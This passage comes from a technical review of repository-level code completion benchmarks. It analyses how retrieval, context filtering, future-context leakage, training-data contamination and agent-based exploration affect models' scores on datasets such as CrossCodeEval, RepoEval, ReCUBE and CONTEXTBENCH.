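Retrieval seems to disrupt far more completions on CrossCodeEval than on RepoEval. Of the 235 Python lines that StarCoder completed exactly from the current file, 192 (82%) became wrong with retrieval. On RepoEval's functions, the 16 losses were 10% of the 158 that had passed. Ding and colleagues count a line as lost if it matched the reference exactly under one prompt and not under the next. This is stricter than passing tests, but that doesn't explain the difference. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* also counts exact matches on single lines, and on RepoBench DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 130 of about 390 correct answers in Python (33%) and 131 of 686 in Java (19%).

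One possible explanation is that StarCoder's 235 correct lines were mostly lucky guesses, since the benchmark excludes the easy items. If being right with one prompt were unrelated to being right with the other, the two sets of correct lines would share about 235 × 419 / 2,665 = 37 lines, compared with the 43 they actually share.

StarCoder correctly completed 419 lines with ordinary retrieval and 560 with retrieval with reference. The two sets share 92 lines, close to the 88 that unrelated sets of those sizes would share. Luck can't easily explain so small an overlap, because some lines are much easier than others, and one model's correct answers under two similar prompts should overlap far more. DeepSeek-Coder's answers did overlap that way on RepoBench, where it kept about 260 correct Python answers, compared with 58 expected by chance.

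CrossCodeEval's Python and Java counts for the other models are also close to chance. The comparison probably paired the wrong items, for example because two output files listed them in different orders. This is an inference from the totals, and rerunning the models on the released data would test it. Such an error would not affect the scores or net gains, but it would make the counts of items lost and gained meaningless.

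It would also undermine the earlier suggestion that larger models lose fewer of their correct answers. With random pairing, the share lost is 100% minus the score with retrieval, which is 93% for the smallest CodeGen model, 88% for the largest and 84% for StarCoder. These are close to the reported 94%, 89% and 82%.

### Teaching a model when to search

Wu and colleagues used item-by-item comparisons to train REPOFORMER, a model that decides whether to search the repository at all. The training has three steps:

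1. They removed 240,000 pieces of code and 120,000 function bodies from public Python repositories, and searched the rest of each repository for similar snippets.
2. StarCoderBase-1B filled every gap twice, with and without the snippets. If the snippets raised edit similarity by any amount, the gap received the label "retrieve".
3. They trained StarCoder models further on two tasks at once. The model had to predict the label from the current file, and it had to write the missing code, with the snippets in its prompt only where they had helped.

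In use, the model reads the current file and computes the probability of a marker that stands for "search". The software searches only if that probability passes a threshold, 20% for most tasks. A search is pointless if the model can already write the missing code or if that code doesn't depend on other files, and the label combines both cases.

REPOFORMER-1B completed 54.40% of RepoEval's lines exactly, against 51.19% for StarCoderBase-1B with retrieval on every item. But most of the gain seems to come from REPOFORMER-1B's extra training rather than from skipping searches. On a test with longer gaps, StarCoderBase-1B reached an edit similarity of 63.73 with retrieval on every item. REPOFORMER-1B reached 69.95 with retrieval on every item and 69.97 when it searched for only 75% of them. Skipping a quarter of the searches saved time but barely changed accuracy.

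Wu and colleagues report that REPOFORMER's decisions not to search were right more than 80% of the time on nearly all tasks, meaning that a search would not have improved the answer. But they also report that retrieval fails to improve about 80% of items, so a tool that skipped searches at random would be right about as often. The training did make bad snippets less damaging, since retrieval worsened fewer answers for REPOFORMER than for StarCoderBase.

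### What the search looks for

Retrieval can also fail because the query describes what the programmer has just written, not what comes next. Ding and colleagues found that a better query helped StarCoder more than a better way of comparing text. Replacing BM25 with UniXcoder or OpenAI's ada raised its exact match on Python lines by less than one point, while adding the reference completion to the BM25 query raised it by more than five.

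Ding and colleagues also found that StarCoder got the names right more often when the retrieved code contained more of the names in the reference completion. They conclude that searches should give more weight to names. But this is only a correlation, and it could arise because lines that use common names would overlap more with other files and be easier to guess.

All three methods look for text that resembles the query. Wang and colleagues' CARET paper also tested DraCo, which traces where the values in the unfinished code come from and fetches the definitions. On CrossCodeEval's Python items, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 6.12% with the current file alone, 14.55% with BM25 and 30.56% with DraCo. The BM25 result alone would therefore still underestimate this model by about half.

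On RepoEval's function calls, however, DraCo scored 25.47%, almost the same as the current file alone (25.33%), while BM25 scored 35.37%. This fits the earlier evidence that RepoEval's answers depend more on examples of similar calls than on definitions.

### Irrelevant snippets and harmful ones

*Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* measures the effect of each snippet separately. The method, called CodeFilter, compares how probable the model finds the reference with and without one snippet in the prompt:

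score = (log-probability with the snippet − log-probability without it) / size of the log-probability without it

StarCoderBase-3B received the ten best-ranked snippets for each of RepoEval's function calls. A snippet counted as helpful if its score was above 10% and harmful if it was below −5%. Only 15% of the snippets were helpful and 5.6% were harmful, while the rest made little difference. About half of the items had no helpful snippet, and 19.81% had at least one harmful snippet.

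The paper then removed snippets of each kind and measured exact match again:

| Snippets in the prompt | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All ten | 47.27 |
| All except the neutral ones | 47.02 |
| All except the harmful ones | 49.96 |
| Only the helpful ones | 49.47 |

Removing the neutral snippets, about four fifths of the total, changed almost nothing, while removing the few harmful ones raised the score by 2.7 points. So irrelevant code wasn't the main problem in this test, which agrees with the finding that random snippets didn't hurt Codex on RepoBench. A real tool couldn't filter snippets this way, because the labels depend on the correct answer.

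CodeFilter therefore trains a model to predict the labels. The cleanest test of the filtering uses a small trained model to pick the snippets and a different model, without that training, to write the code, so the extra training can't improve the writing. When the prompt included the code on both sides of the gap, exact match rose by 4.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.1 for StarCoderBase-15B. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest score of the eight models, gained 0.15. Stronger models may be better at ignoring bad snippets, but one model is weak evidence for that.

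### Snippets that only help together

A method that scores each snippet alone can misjudge combinations. An interface declaration may be useless without the code that implements it, and two snippets that are each helpful may contradict each other. Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *REPOSHAPLEY*, approach the problem with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gain among its members. For snippet i among K snippets, it is

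φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the improvement in the reference's log-probability when the prompt contains the snippets in S. The formula averages what snippet i adds over every order in which the snippets could join the prompt. Suppose two snippets add nothing alone but 1 together. Whichever joins second adds the whole 1, so each gets a value of 1/2. Scoring them separately would give both 0 and discard them.

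Ten snippets can form 1,024 sets, too many to run through the model for every training example. Huo and colleagues therefore run the model once per snippet and use a simple formula to estimate each set's value from those individual effects. If two snippets have no effect alone, the formula gives the pair no value, even if the two help together, which is the case that motivates the method. To compensate, they also let the model write the code with a limited number of real combinations, including some pairs and triples, and keep the best. They acknowledge that this can miss snippets that are weak alone and useful together.

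Their results suggest that the method's gains come mostly from trying real combinations of snippets. They trained StarCoderBase-1B on labels made in different ways and tested it on RepoEval. The full method completed 61.34% of lines and 53.62% of function calls exactly, compared with 58.45% and 48.46% when the labels came from single snippets. Without the check on real combinations, the scores fell to 38.50% and 36.15%, below the original model's 43.14% and 38.03% with no retrieved code.

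The full method also kept snippets that the search had ranked low, and on function calls these made up 24% of the snippets it kept. This shows that the search's ranking is unreliable. But a low-ranked snippet can be useful on its own, so the 24% doesn't measure how often snippets help only in combination.

### Outdated code

Contradictory snippets are easiest to study when one is an old version of the other. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues described earlier, the two models usually made outdated calls when given an outdated signature, and never did when given no signature. But each model completed at most one task correctly in either condition. A benchmark that reports only correct answers would therefore hardly distinguish outdated context from no context.

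The difference would matter to a programmer because the wrong calls looked plausible. Of the two models' 28 outdated calls, 22 left out an argument that the current function requires and 5 included one that it no longer accepts.

Weng and colleagues also put both versions of the signature in the prompt without marking which was current. Qwen then made outdated calls in 4 of the 17 tasks and gpt-4.1-mini in 5, whichever version came first. Neither model made outdated calls when given only the current signature, so adding the old version made completions worse, though much less than supplying only the old version did.

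The experiment shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is. It used only 17 tasks, all from well-known Python libraries, and its prompts told the models to rely on the retrieved code. An editor that searches the latest version of the files would retrieve outdated code less often than one that uses an out-of-date index.

### Code that works but isn't secure

More context can improve one measure and leave another almost unchanged. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built the 145 tasks in *A.S.E 2.0* from publicly recorded security flaws in 51 open-source projects. In each task, they removed the vulnerable code and asked a model to rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention any threat. They then ran ordinary tests and a real attack, but code that passes the tests can still be open to the attack.

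One flaw made the GIF reader in the image library libjpeg-turbo crash on images of zero width. The library's readers for other formats reject such images. With each of four retrieved contexts that lacked this check, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the tests but was vulnerable to the attack in every run. When a search happened to find the check in the reader for Targa images, GPT-5.4 copied it, and the code was secure every time.

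Yu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4, with several kinds of context. The local-only prompt contains the whole current file except the gap. The placebo prompt adds security code from an unrelated project. The "reference context" prompt adds code that experts picked from the repository because it enforces the missing protection or lies on the attack path. This code does not contain the answer. The remaining prompts add code chosen by automatic methods. The table gives percentages of all attempts, averaged over the models.

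| Context | Passes the tests | Passes and resists the attack | Passes but is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 56.9 | 12.6 | 44.3 |
| Placebo | 56.2 | 12.9 | 43.3 |
| BM25, as in CrossCodeEval | 60.3 | 11.5 | 48.8 |
| Several searches combined (ProCC) | 65.1 | 14.9 | 50.2 |
| Code picked by the agent Claude Code | 63.8 | 16.3 | 47.5 |
| Reference context | 62.3 | 24.8 | 37.5 |

The placebo tests whether the 12.2-point gain from the reference context could be a priming effect, in which any text about security makes a model more careful. The placebo was longer than the reference context (3,900 tokens on average against 2,700) but raised the secure rate by only 0.3 points, so the gain must come mainly from the content of the project's own code. Yu and colleagues say that the placebo limits how large the priming effect could be but doesn't isolate it, because code from another project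 can still teach a general precaution. Most completion studies include no such control, so they can't separate the value of the right code from the effect of a longer prompt full of code.

Of the eleven automatic methods designed to help code work, five lowered the share of code that passed the tests, by up to 4.8 points, and the best raised it by 8.2 points. These effects are small next to the gains on CrossCodeEval, probably because the models saw the whole current file and the median gap was only ten lines. None of the eleven reliably changed the secure rate compared with the local-only prompt. However, 99 of the 145 tasks depend on protection that a programmer could infer from the reference context but not from the current file and the description. A prompt with nearly enough context for working code can therefore have far too little for secure code.

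Yu and colleagues also deliberately added one vulnerable example from the same project, which raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, even though the correct safeguard was still in the prompt. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. This fits CodeFilter's finding that misleading snippets matter much more than useless ones. Length still matters indirectly. Placing the safeguard in the middle of the context lowered the secure rate by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points at 64,000, and longer retrieved contexts were more likely to include a vulnerable example.

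### Choosing among contexts and answers

Different searches help with different lines, so always using the same search misses some correct answers. In the CARET paper, Wang and colleagues prepared two contexts for each item, one built mainly from definitions and the other from similar text, and drew ten answers from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with each. The model solved some items only with the first context and others only with the second. Picking the better context for each item with hindsight would have gained up to 6.0 points over the better fixed choice, and picking the best of ten answers with hindsight would have gained up to 18.4 points over a single answer.

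No tool has hindsight, but the answers themselves give a clue. When at least nine of the ten were identical, that answer was correct 72–89% of the time. When no answer appeared more than twice, the most common one was correct only 2–8% of the time. CARET uses this signal as follows:

1. It draws ten answers with the first context.
2. If fewer than two of them agree, it draws ten more with the other context and continues with whichever set agrees more.
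3. If at least eight of the ten agree, it returns that answer.
4. Otherwise, it scores each distinct answer, mainly by how probable the answer makes the code after the cursor and partly by how often it appeared.

Across six models and three benchmarks, CARET raised exact match by an average of 10.8 points over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and used about 1.45 times the computation. But the greedy baseline put the current file and code from other files in one prompt, which was often a poor choice. On RepoEval's line completions, four of the six models did worse with that prompt than with the current file alone. Compared with the best single-answer method for each model and benchmark, CARET gained 6.3 points on average, and 2.0 points on CrossCodeEval.

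Some of that gain comes from the code after the cursor, which none of the single-answer prompts contained. Still, the models are the same and had no further training, and CARET chooses without using the correct answer. A benchmark that fixes one search method and accepts one answer can therefore understate a model even when its prompt includes other files. The largest models tested had about seven billion parameters, so the gain for frontier models could be quite different.

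## What biases do cross-file benchmarks have of their own?

Cross-file benchmarks select lines that need other files, so they can exaggerate how much a model loses in ordinary work when it sees only the current file. They can also inflate scores, because researchers build them from finished projects. These projects contain code that developers had not yet written when they wrote the line being completed, and a model may have seen the code in training.

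### How often does real work need another file?

In the mixture formula, the shortfall is q(u − g), where q is the share of items that need other files. CrossCodeEval's selection and filters put q close to 1. The gap it measures therefore differs from the one a programmer would notice over a working day, which depends on how often real completions need another file.

The most direct evidence comes from *When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn et al., 2019), which analysed logs of 15,245 completions that 66 developers accepted while writing C# in Visual Studio. Each completion was a single name picked from a list, not a whole line written by a language model. About half involved types declared in the developer's own project, and the rest were split about evenly between C#'s core library and third-party libraries. Calls to the project's own methods were the largest single category, at more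 than a quarter of all completions.

Neither figure is q, because the type may be declared in the current file, and a method from another file may already appear a few lines above the cursor. Hellendoorn and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is common. Their most accurate model counted short sequences of tokens, and they scored it by averaging 1/rank, so a correct answer ranked second counts as 50%. The model scored 14.9% with its training data alone and 43.5% when it could also count tokens from the current file, other files and the developer's earlier completions. Most of the gain came from the current file. This comparison understates how much the other files help, though, because the logs did not store whole projects and the researchers had to rebuild them from the files each developer edited.

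The logs also leave out cases that might change the results. Developers cancelled about 20% of nearly 200,000 completion events, and the logs contain no right answer for those. Nor can the logs include names that Visual Studio failed to offer.

The share also depends on whether one counts completions or time. The slowest 10% of accepted completions took up more than half of the time developers spent on completion. Calls to methods from the project or third-party libraries made up 46% of completions but 60% of the time. Missing context from other files may therefore affect developers more than a simple count suggests.

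Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models for Code Completion*, collected a later and much larger set of logs, with more than 600,000 valid completions from over 1,200 users of their own editor plugin. They studied 1,690 requests by hand and attributed 66.3% of the failures to the models' limitations, 24.4% to inappropriate use and 9.3% to valid requests that developers overwrote. The three models saw only the current file, so the logs can't show how many of the failures context from other files would have prevented.

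Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues (2026) had access to over one billion logged completions, which they used to define the six categories of task in *DevBench*, such as using a library or continuing a pattern. To protect users' privacy, they had GPT-4o write 1,800 new items in those categories, and people reviewed them. Every item must be solvable from the code before and after the gap, so q is zero by design. The library items use specialised libraries such as Tornado, a public Python package, although Hellendoorn and colleagues found that about half of real completions concerned the project's own types. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did best on the items with only 10 to 20 lines of context, passing 90.3%. DevBench is based on what developers do, but it can't be used to measure how often they need another file.

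*HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) labelled 400 functions that developers had added to popular open-source projects. In this set, 47.5% of the Python functions and 56.5% of the Java ones call project code outside their own class, most of it in other files. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) built a benchmark called RepoExec from 355 Python functions, of which 22.8% depend on another file. Both sets are selective, since HumanEvo's functions all came with new tests and RepoExec's have thorough descriptions and outputs that a test can check. The shares are also probably too high for single lines, because a function counts as needing another file if just one of its lines does.

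The figures run from about 23% to 57%, and none of them measures how often a developer could not have completed the code from the current file. With the invented accuracies used earlier (g = 10% and u = 60%), the shortfall would be 12.5 points at a q of 25%, 25 points at 50% and 45 points at 90%. CrossCodeEval's gap could therefore be two to four times as large as the gap in everyday coding, or more if the current file already shows many of the names in these counts.

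### Code that did not exist yet

To make a test item, researchers usually take a finished project and delete the piece that the model has to write. The remaining code can still refer to the deleted piece. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which `target_file.py` defines two functions, `compute` and `save`. A benchmark that tests whether a model can write `save` deletes its definition, but `caller_file.py` still imports `save`, calls it on the result of `compute` next to a comment about saving to disk, and then prints the word "saved". The list of exported names in `target_file.py` also still includes `save`.

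None of this would normally have existed when the developer first wrote `save`. Ma and colleagues call the problem future-context leakage, a term they take from Zheng and colleagues. A search finds the callers easily because they contain the function's name, and it may also find the tests used to check the model's answer. Automatically deleting the import and the call would leave the comment and the printed message in place.

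Whether such code counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark is meant to imitate. Some programmers write the tests or the calling code first, and anyone rewriting an old function can see the code that uses it. Ma and colleagues imitate a developer adding a new function, and in that case the calling code is clearly a leak.

They list CrossCodeEval and RepoBench among the affected benchmarks, but they measured only whole functions. The problem is probably smaller for single lines like the `CaseConverter` one, which calls a method that may well have existed before the line was written. In that case, the leak would come from later calls to the same method. CrossCodeEval also has limited later code because its repositories were less than six months old when Ding and colleagues collected them.

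Code below the cursor, which CARET uses to choose among candidate answers, can leak in the same way. Wang and colleagues treat it as available because mid-file completion is common in these benchmarks and in the training of fill-in-the-middle models, but a developer may not have written that code yet. If the file were written from top to bottom, the lines below the gap that mention `order1.id` would not exist yet, and CARET would lose some of its gain.

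Izadi and colleagues found that tests on finished code did not reflect how their models performed in live use. They suspect this is because models learn from complete code but have to work on incomplete code. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) takes its test items from real code changes, partly because of Hellendoorn and colleagues' criticism of artificial benchmarks.

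### Removing the later code with an agent

Ma and colleagues measured the leak on REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular open-source projects. A model receives a function's signature and description and must write the body, which then has to pass tests. For each function, they made a cleaned copy of the repository that imitates its state before the function existed:

1. A parser lists the places that seem to call the function.
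2. An agent deletes the function and its callers, along with related comments and imports, and edits the surrounding code so that the project still works.
3. Another agent looks for remaining traces and scores the result from 0 to 5. If the score is below 4, the cleaning starts again.

They then tested their own method, SpecAgent, which prepares context for a file before the developer starts typing. One agent collects useful code from the repository, and another predicts which functions the developer might add and drafts them. A smaller model then writes the function from a prompt that includes nine pieces of collected code and three drafts. The table gives pass rates in percent.

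| Agent that prepares the context | Model that writes the function | Cleaned repository | Uncleaned repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 27.86 | 30.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.96 | 34.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B | 20.20 | 24.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.69 | 27.14 |

The uncleaned repository raised the score in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 6.3 points, or 24 to 62 functions. It can also change the gap between models. With Claude preparing the context, the two Qwen models tied on the cleaned repository, but the larger one led by 33 functions on the uncleaned one. With Qwen3-Coder preparing the context, the larger model's lead was bigger on the cleaned repository, so there is no simple rule for correcting the effect.

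Some of the difference may not be leakage. In the uncleaned runs, SpecAgent worked under the same conditions as ordinary search methods, which are given the signature and description of the function they are searching for. If its agents also used that information, part of the gain came from knowing which function the developer wanted, which is information a real tool would have at that point.

The cleaning can also leave new traces. In an example from Ma and colleagues, their agent deleted `color_palette`, a function in the plotting library seaborn, along with its callers. To keep one of the calling files working, the agent added a helper called `_process_palette`, which repeats much of the deleted function's opening logic. Ma and colleagues present this as a successful removal, but a search could find the helper and give the model part of the answer. Scores on cleaned repositories may therefore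 still be slightly too high. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their cleaned copies are synthetic and that results on real project histories could differ.

### Context chosen by an agent that saw the answer

The same experiments compare sources of context. The completion model always receives the code before and after the gap, so the table's first row is an in-file score.

| Code from other files | Repository searched | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
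|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.22 | 18.37 |
| BM25 | Uncleaned | 17.55 | 18.88 |
| CodeSage, an embedding model | Uncleaned | 15.41 | 16.94 |
| Code collected by an agent | Cleaned | 20.92 | 23.27 |
| Functions drafted by an agent | Cleaned | 22.35 | 23.67 |
| Both of these (SpecAgent) | Cleaned | 27.86 | 27.96 |
| Context from an agent that saw the answer | Uncleaned | 40.20 | 40.10 |

With the context in the last row, Qwen3-8B solved 235 more functions than it did without other files. This is good evidence that many of its in-file failures came from the prompt and not from a fixed limit of the model. The first two rows alone would make other files seem almost irrelevant, because BM25 helped the model solve only 13 more functions, even though it could search code written after the target functions.

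The 40.20% that Ma and colleagues call an upper bound isn't a strict one. The agent in the last row read the finished function before it chose the context. A filter then removed anything that looked like a copy of the function, but the choice of context still gives information about the answer. If a project has thousands of functions and the prompt contains the three that the answer calls, the prompt reveals much of the answer. Retrieval with reference has the same weakness. Some of the 24 points therefore come from hints that no real search could provide.

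The limit also depends on which agent does the choosing. When Qwen3-Coder replaced Claude, the score for Qwen3-8B fell from 40.20% to 27.04%, even though both agents had access to the answer. That is lower than the 27.86% SpecAgent reached using Claude without the answer. A better agent than Claude might raise the limit above 40.20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote SpecAgent's drafts, and Qwen3-8B could copy from them. Part of SpecAgent's gain may therefore come from the stronger model, and the rest comes from information about the project.

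### Returning the repository to an earlier date

Zheng and colleagues took 200 Python and 200 Java functions from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. For each function, they restored the whole repository to its state just before the change, then compared the results with those from the latest version. For a function that a Django developer had added in January 2019, a search of the latest version returned code from September 2022, more than three years later.

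The table gives GPT-4's pass rates, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Context in the prompt | Python, latest version | Python, restored version | Java, latest version | Java, restored version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets found by search | 34.5 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| Current file only | 34.5 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 13.5 |

Zheng and colleagues report overestimates of 10.0% to 61.1% across seven models and several kinds of context. They divide the fall in the score by the inflated score, which understates the inflation. In the most extreme case, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's score in Java fell from 18% to 7%, so using the latest version had made it more than two and a half times as high.

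Using the latest version of the repository inflated the current-file scores about as much as the other scores, because the current file also gains code over time. It added 7.5 points to GPT-4's current-file score in Python and 8.5 in Java, compared with 8.0 and 6.0 with search. Leakage therefore doesn't always exaggerate the benefit of other files. When Zheng and colleagues added files from the same folder to the current file, GPT-4 solved at most one more function out of 200 in each language, with either version of the repository. But the prompts held only 4,096 tokens, which left little room for other files, so a longer prompt could give a different result.

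Functions that depend on more of the project, which cross-file benchmarks favour, were more exposed to the leak. With the restored version, scores fell by an average of 30.9% for functions that call code outside their own class and 14.0% for those that rely only on code within it.

Using the latest version can also hide code that would have helped. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a function dates from 2015, when the project contained very similar code that was later deleted. In Java, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 10 functions only with the restored version and 20 only with the latest one. The models' output was partly random, so some of these differences are due to chance, but they suggest that the two errors partly cancel out in the average.

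### Code that the model saw in training

Restoring an old version of a repository doesn't remove the newer version from a model's training data. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the function descriptions to reduce this problem, but they warn that the projects they used date from before 2023 and may be in the models' training data. RepoEval used repositories created in 2022 to avoid such overlap, but StarCoder's training data later included them.

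Hai and colleagues tried to measure how well models already knew several benchmarks. One of their measures is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Very low values can be a sign of memorised text. The other measure, n-gram overlap, is higher when the model reproduces more short runs of tokens from the benchmark.

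| Model | Perplexity: HumanEval | Perplexity: RepoEval | Perplexity: RepoExec | Overlap: HumanEval | Overlap: RepoEval | Overlap: RepoExec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.10 | 177.99 | 120.77 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 1.96 | 90.71 | 72.77 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 1.96 | 72.66 | 126.51 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Hai and colleagues conclude that HumanEval has leaked into training data and that RepoExec has leaked very little, about as much as RepoEval. For each model, the perplexities of RepoEval and RepoExec are at least 37 times as high as HumanEval's, but the overlap scores differ by at most a factor of two. Perplexity also depends on how ordinary a text is, and HumanEval's short, simple problems would be easy to predict even for a model that had never seen them. The perplexities of RepoEval and RepoExec seem too high for normal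 source code, which suggests that the researchers' method of measurement raised them.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. On DevEval, another repository benchmark, CodeLlama-7B-Python has the same overlap as on HumanEval (0.43) but a perplexity of 32.14.

These leakage figures also apply only to the three models measured. StarCoder isn't one of them, so the figures can't show how much of RepoEval it has memorized.

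## How should a model be tested on a realistic repository?

After restoring a repository to the right date, a tester still has to decide how the model will access it. Three methods are common, and their scores mean different things.

A retriever can choose snippets and add them to the prompt, usually up to a fixed number of tokens, as in CrossCodeEval. The score then depends on both the model and the retriever. *Rivet* (Pan, 2026) separates their effects by running several methods of choosing code with the same four models, under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

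The tester can also put every file in one prompt. The result then doesn't depend on a search finding the right definitions, so the score comes closest to measuring the model alone. However, the score also depends on how well the model handles a very long prompt, and the method only works if the whole project fits in the model's context window.

An agent searches and reads the repository itself over several steps. Its score measures the whole system, including the model, tools, instructions, and limits on time and cost.

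The test should match how the model will be used. A long search is too slow for an editor that suggests a line while the programmer types, so a realistic test gives the model snippets chosen from the repository. Someone who plans to have an agent do whole tasks should test that agent.

### One long prompt or an agent?

Few studies run the same models on the same tasks both ways. Hong, Ascoli and Choi did so in *ReCUBE* (March 2026). They chose 20 popular GitHub repositories created after January 2025, the training cutoff of the newest model they tested. They divided these by hand into 40 groups of files, each group with a distinct purpose, and selected up to ten central Python files from each group, 366 in all.

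Each task removes one file's import statements and function bodies but keeps the function signatures and any descriptions. The model must then rebuild the file. Its context contains the other files in the group, the group's documentation and details of the libraries it uses. This context averages 71,000 tokens and never exceeds 111,000.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 10,785 tests, about 29 per file, after studying how the project's code calls the missing functions. Hong and colleagues kept only tests that the original files passed. About 59% of the tests use the file as other files would, and the rest check its internal logic. The table gives the percentage of files that passed all their tests.

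| Model | Input limit (tokens) | Full prompt | Agent | Agent with caller tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 21.76 | 23.82 | 25.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 | 25.34 | 25.76 | 28.45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 | 33.43 | 31.22 | 38.78 |
| GPT-5 | – | 37.57 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5 had the best score with the full prompt, and its files passed 60.43% of their tests on average. (No whole number of files out of 366 gives 37.57%, but 136 out of 362 does, so the scores seem to leave out a few files.)

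Code that other files call was harder to rebuild than internal logic. GPT-5 passed all the outside tests for 35.37% of files and all the internal tests for 45.65%. Files have more outside tests, which makes a perfect result less likely, but the average share of tests passed was also lower for outside tests (57.24% against 63.74%).

We don't know the highest score a model could get on this benchmark. More than half of the files have no descriptions of their functions, so the model has to infer what the functions do from the rest of the project, and some tests may check behaviour that nobody could infer. Other files in the repository contain calls to the missing functions. Those calls wouldn't exist yet if a developer were writing a new file, so in that setting they would be future-context leakage. Hong and colleagues keep them because they want to measure how well a model uses a repository.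 Their scores therefore reflect a model's ability to rebuild a lost file better than its ability to write a new one.

The agent in the fourth column explored the files with ordinary shell commands. Hong and colleagues conclude that this helps most when a model's input limit is tight, and that it helps less and eventually hurts as the limit grows. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. With the agent, Devstral gained seven files, Qwen3-Coder gained one, and GPT-5 Mini lost eight, but the three models also differ in much more than their input limits.

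A version of the benchmark with longer contexts gives better evidence. Hong and colleagues made it by merging groups from the same repository, which raised the context to 146,000 tokens on average and 338,000 at most, for 138 tasks. With the full prompt, Devstral passed only 13.72% of tests on average, and 54 of the tasks were too long for it to process. As an agent, it passed 33.74%. The other two models did slightly better with the full prompt. Qwen3-Coder passed 38.36% that way and 35.48% as an agent, and GPT-5 Mini passed 55.86% and 54.47%. So running a model as an agent helps a great deal when the repository doesn't fit in the prompt, and it made little difference otherwise for these models.

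*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check the fix. GPT-5-nano fixed 31 of 100 bugs as an agent. It fixed none when given a single prompt of 64,000 tokens, and missing information can't explain that result because the prompt included every file the fix needed.

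Prompt length may not explain all of it either. Many answers were patches (lists of lines to remove and add) that had wrong line numbers or were for files that didn't exist. An agent can edit a file and look at the result, but a model answering once has to get the patch format right without checking. *ReCUBE* avoids this difficulty by having the model write the whole file. Raju and colleagues also found that the agents' conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. They conclude that agents succeed by dividing the work into short steps, so an agent's score is weak evidence of how well its model handles a long prompt.

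### What the caller tools added

Hong and colleagues also gave the agent tools based on a map of the project, which records the files, classes and functions and how they import, call and inherit from one another. The map leaves out the file to be rebuilt. The main tool lists the code that calls the missing functions and how often it calls them. It also lists related classes, neighbouring files, and files with a similar structure. A second tool lets the agent query the map with short scripts, and a third checks the syntax of its answer.

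The tools raised the agent's score by 1.9 points with Devstral, 2.7 with Qwen3-Coder and 7.6 with GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini with the tools completed four more files than GPT-5 did with the full prompt. The cost stayed at about 12 cents per task, and on the larger version the tools lowered it from 14.1 to 11.7 cents.

It is less clear that finding the callers produced the gain. Hong and colleagues compared the number of calling files the ordinary agent opened with the number of tests its answer passed. The correlation was close to zero across all tasks, but about 0.4 for both models they examined in one of the harder of four difficulty levels. They didn't test the tools separately, so the list of similar files or the syntax check could account for part of the improvement.

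### Checking whether the agent found the right code

When an agent fails, its final score doesn't show whether it missed the relevant code, found it but didn't use it, or couldn't have solved the task anyway. *CONTEXTBENCH* (February 2026) therefore scores what the agent retrieved. It has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages, all from existing benchmarks of real bug reports and feature requests.

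Experienced developers marked the code needed for each task in several steps:

1. A developer started from the real fix and traced the code it depends on.
2. GPT-5 received only that code and made several attempts at the task. If at least one passed the tests, the context counted as sufficient.
3. Another developer removed anything unnecessary, and the two agreed on a final version.

If GPT-5 failed, two more developers repeated the work separately, and then all three agreed on a context, so not every final context was confirmed by a passing attempt. The choice of code also depends on the real fix, although other fixes may be correct. But for 82 tasks with two different working fixes, the two sets of needed code were about 95% the same.

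Four models ran in the same simple agent on 500 of the harder tasks. Recall is the share of the needed lines that the agent retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved lines that were needed.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

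The two models that found most of the needed code also solved the most tasks, and the paper calls retrieval quality a meaningful predictor of success. A comparison of four models isn't enough to show that better searching caused the better results, since a stronger model may be better at both searching and solving tasks.

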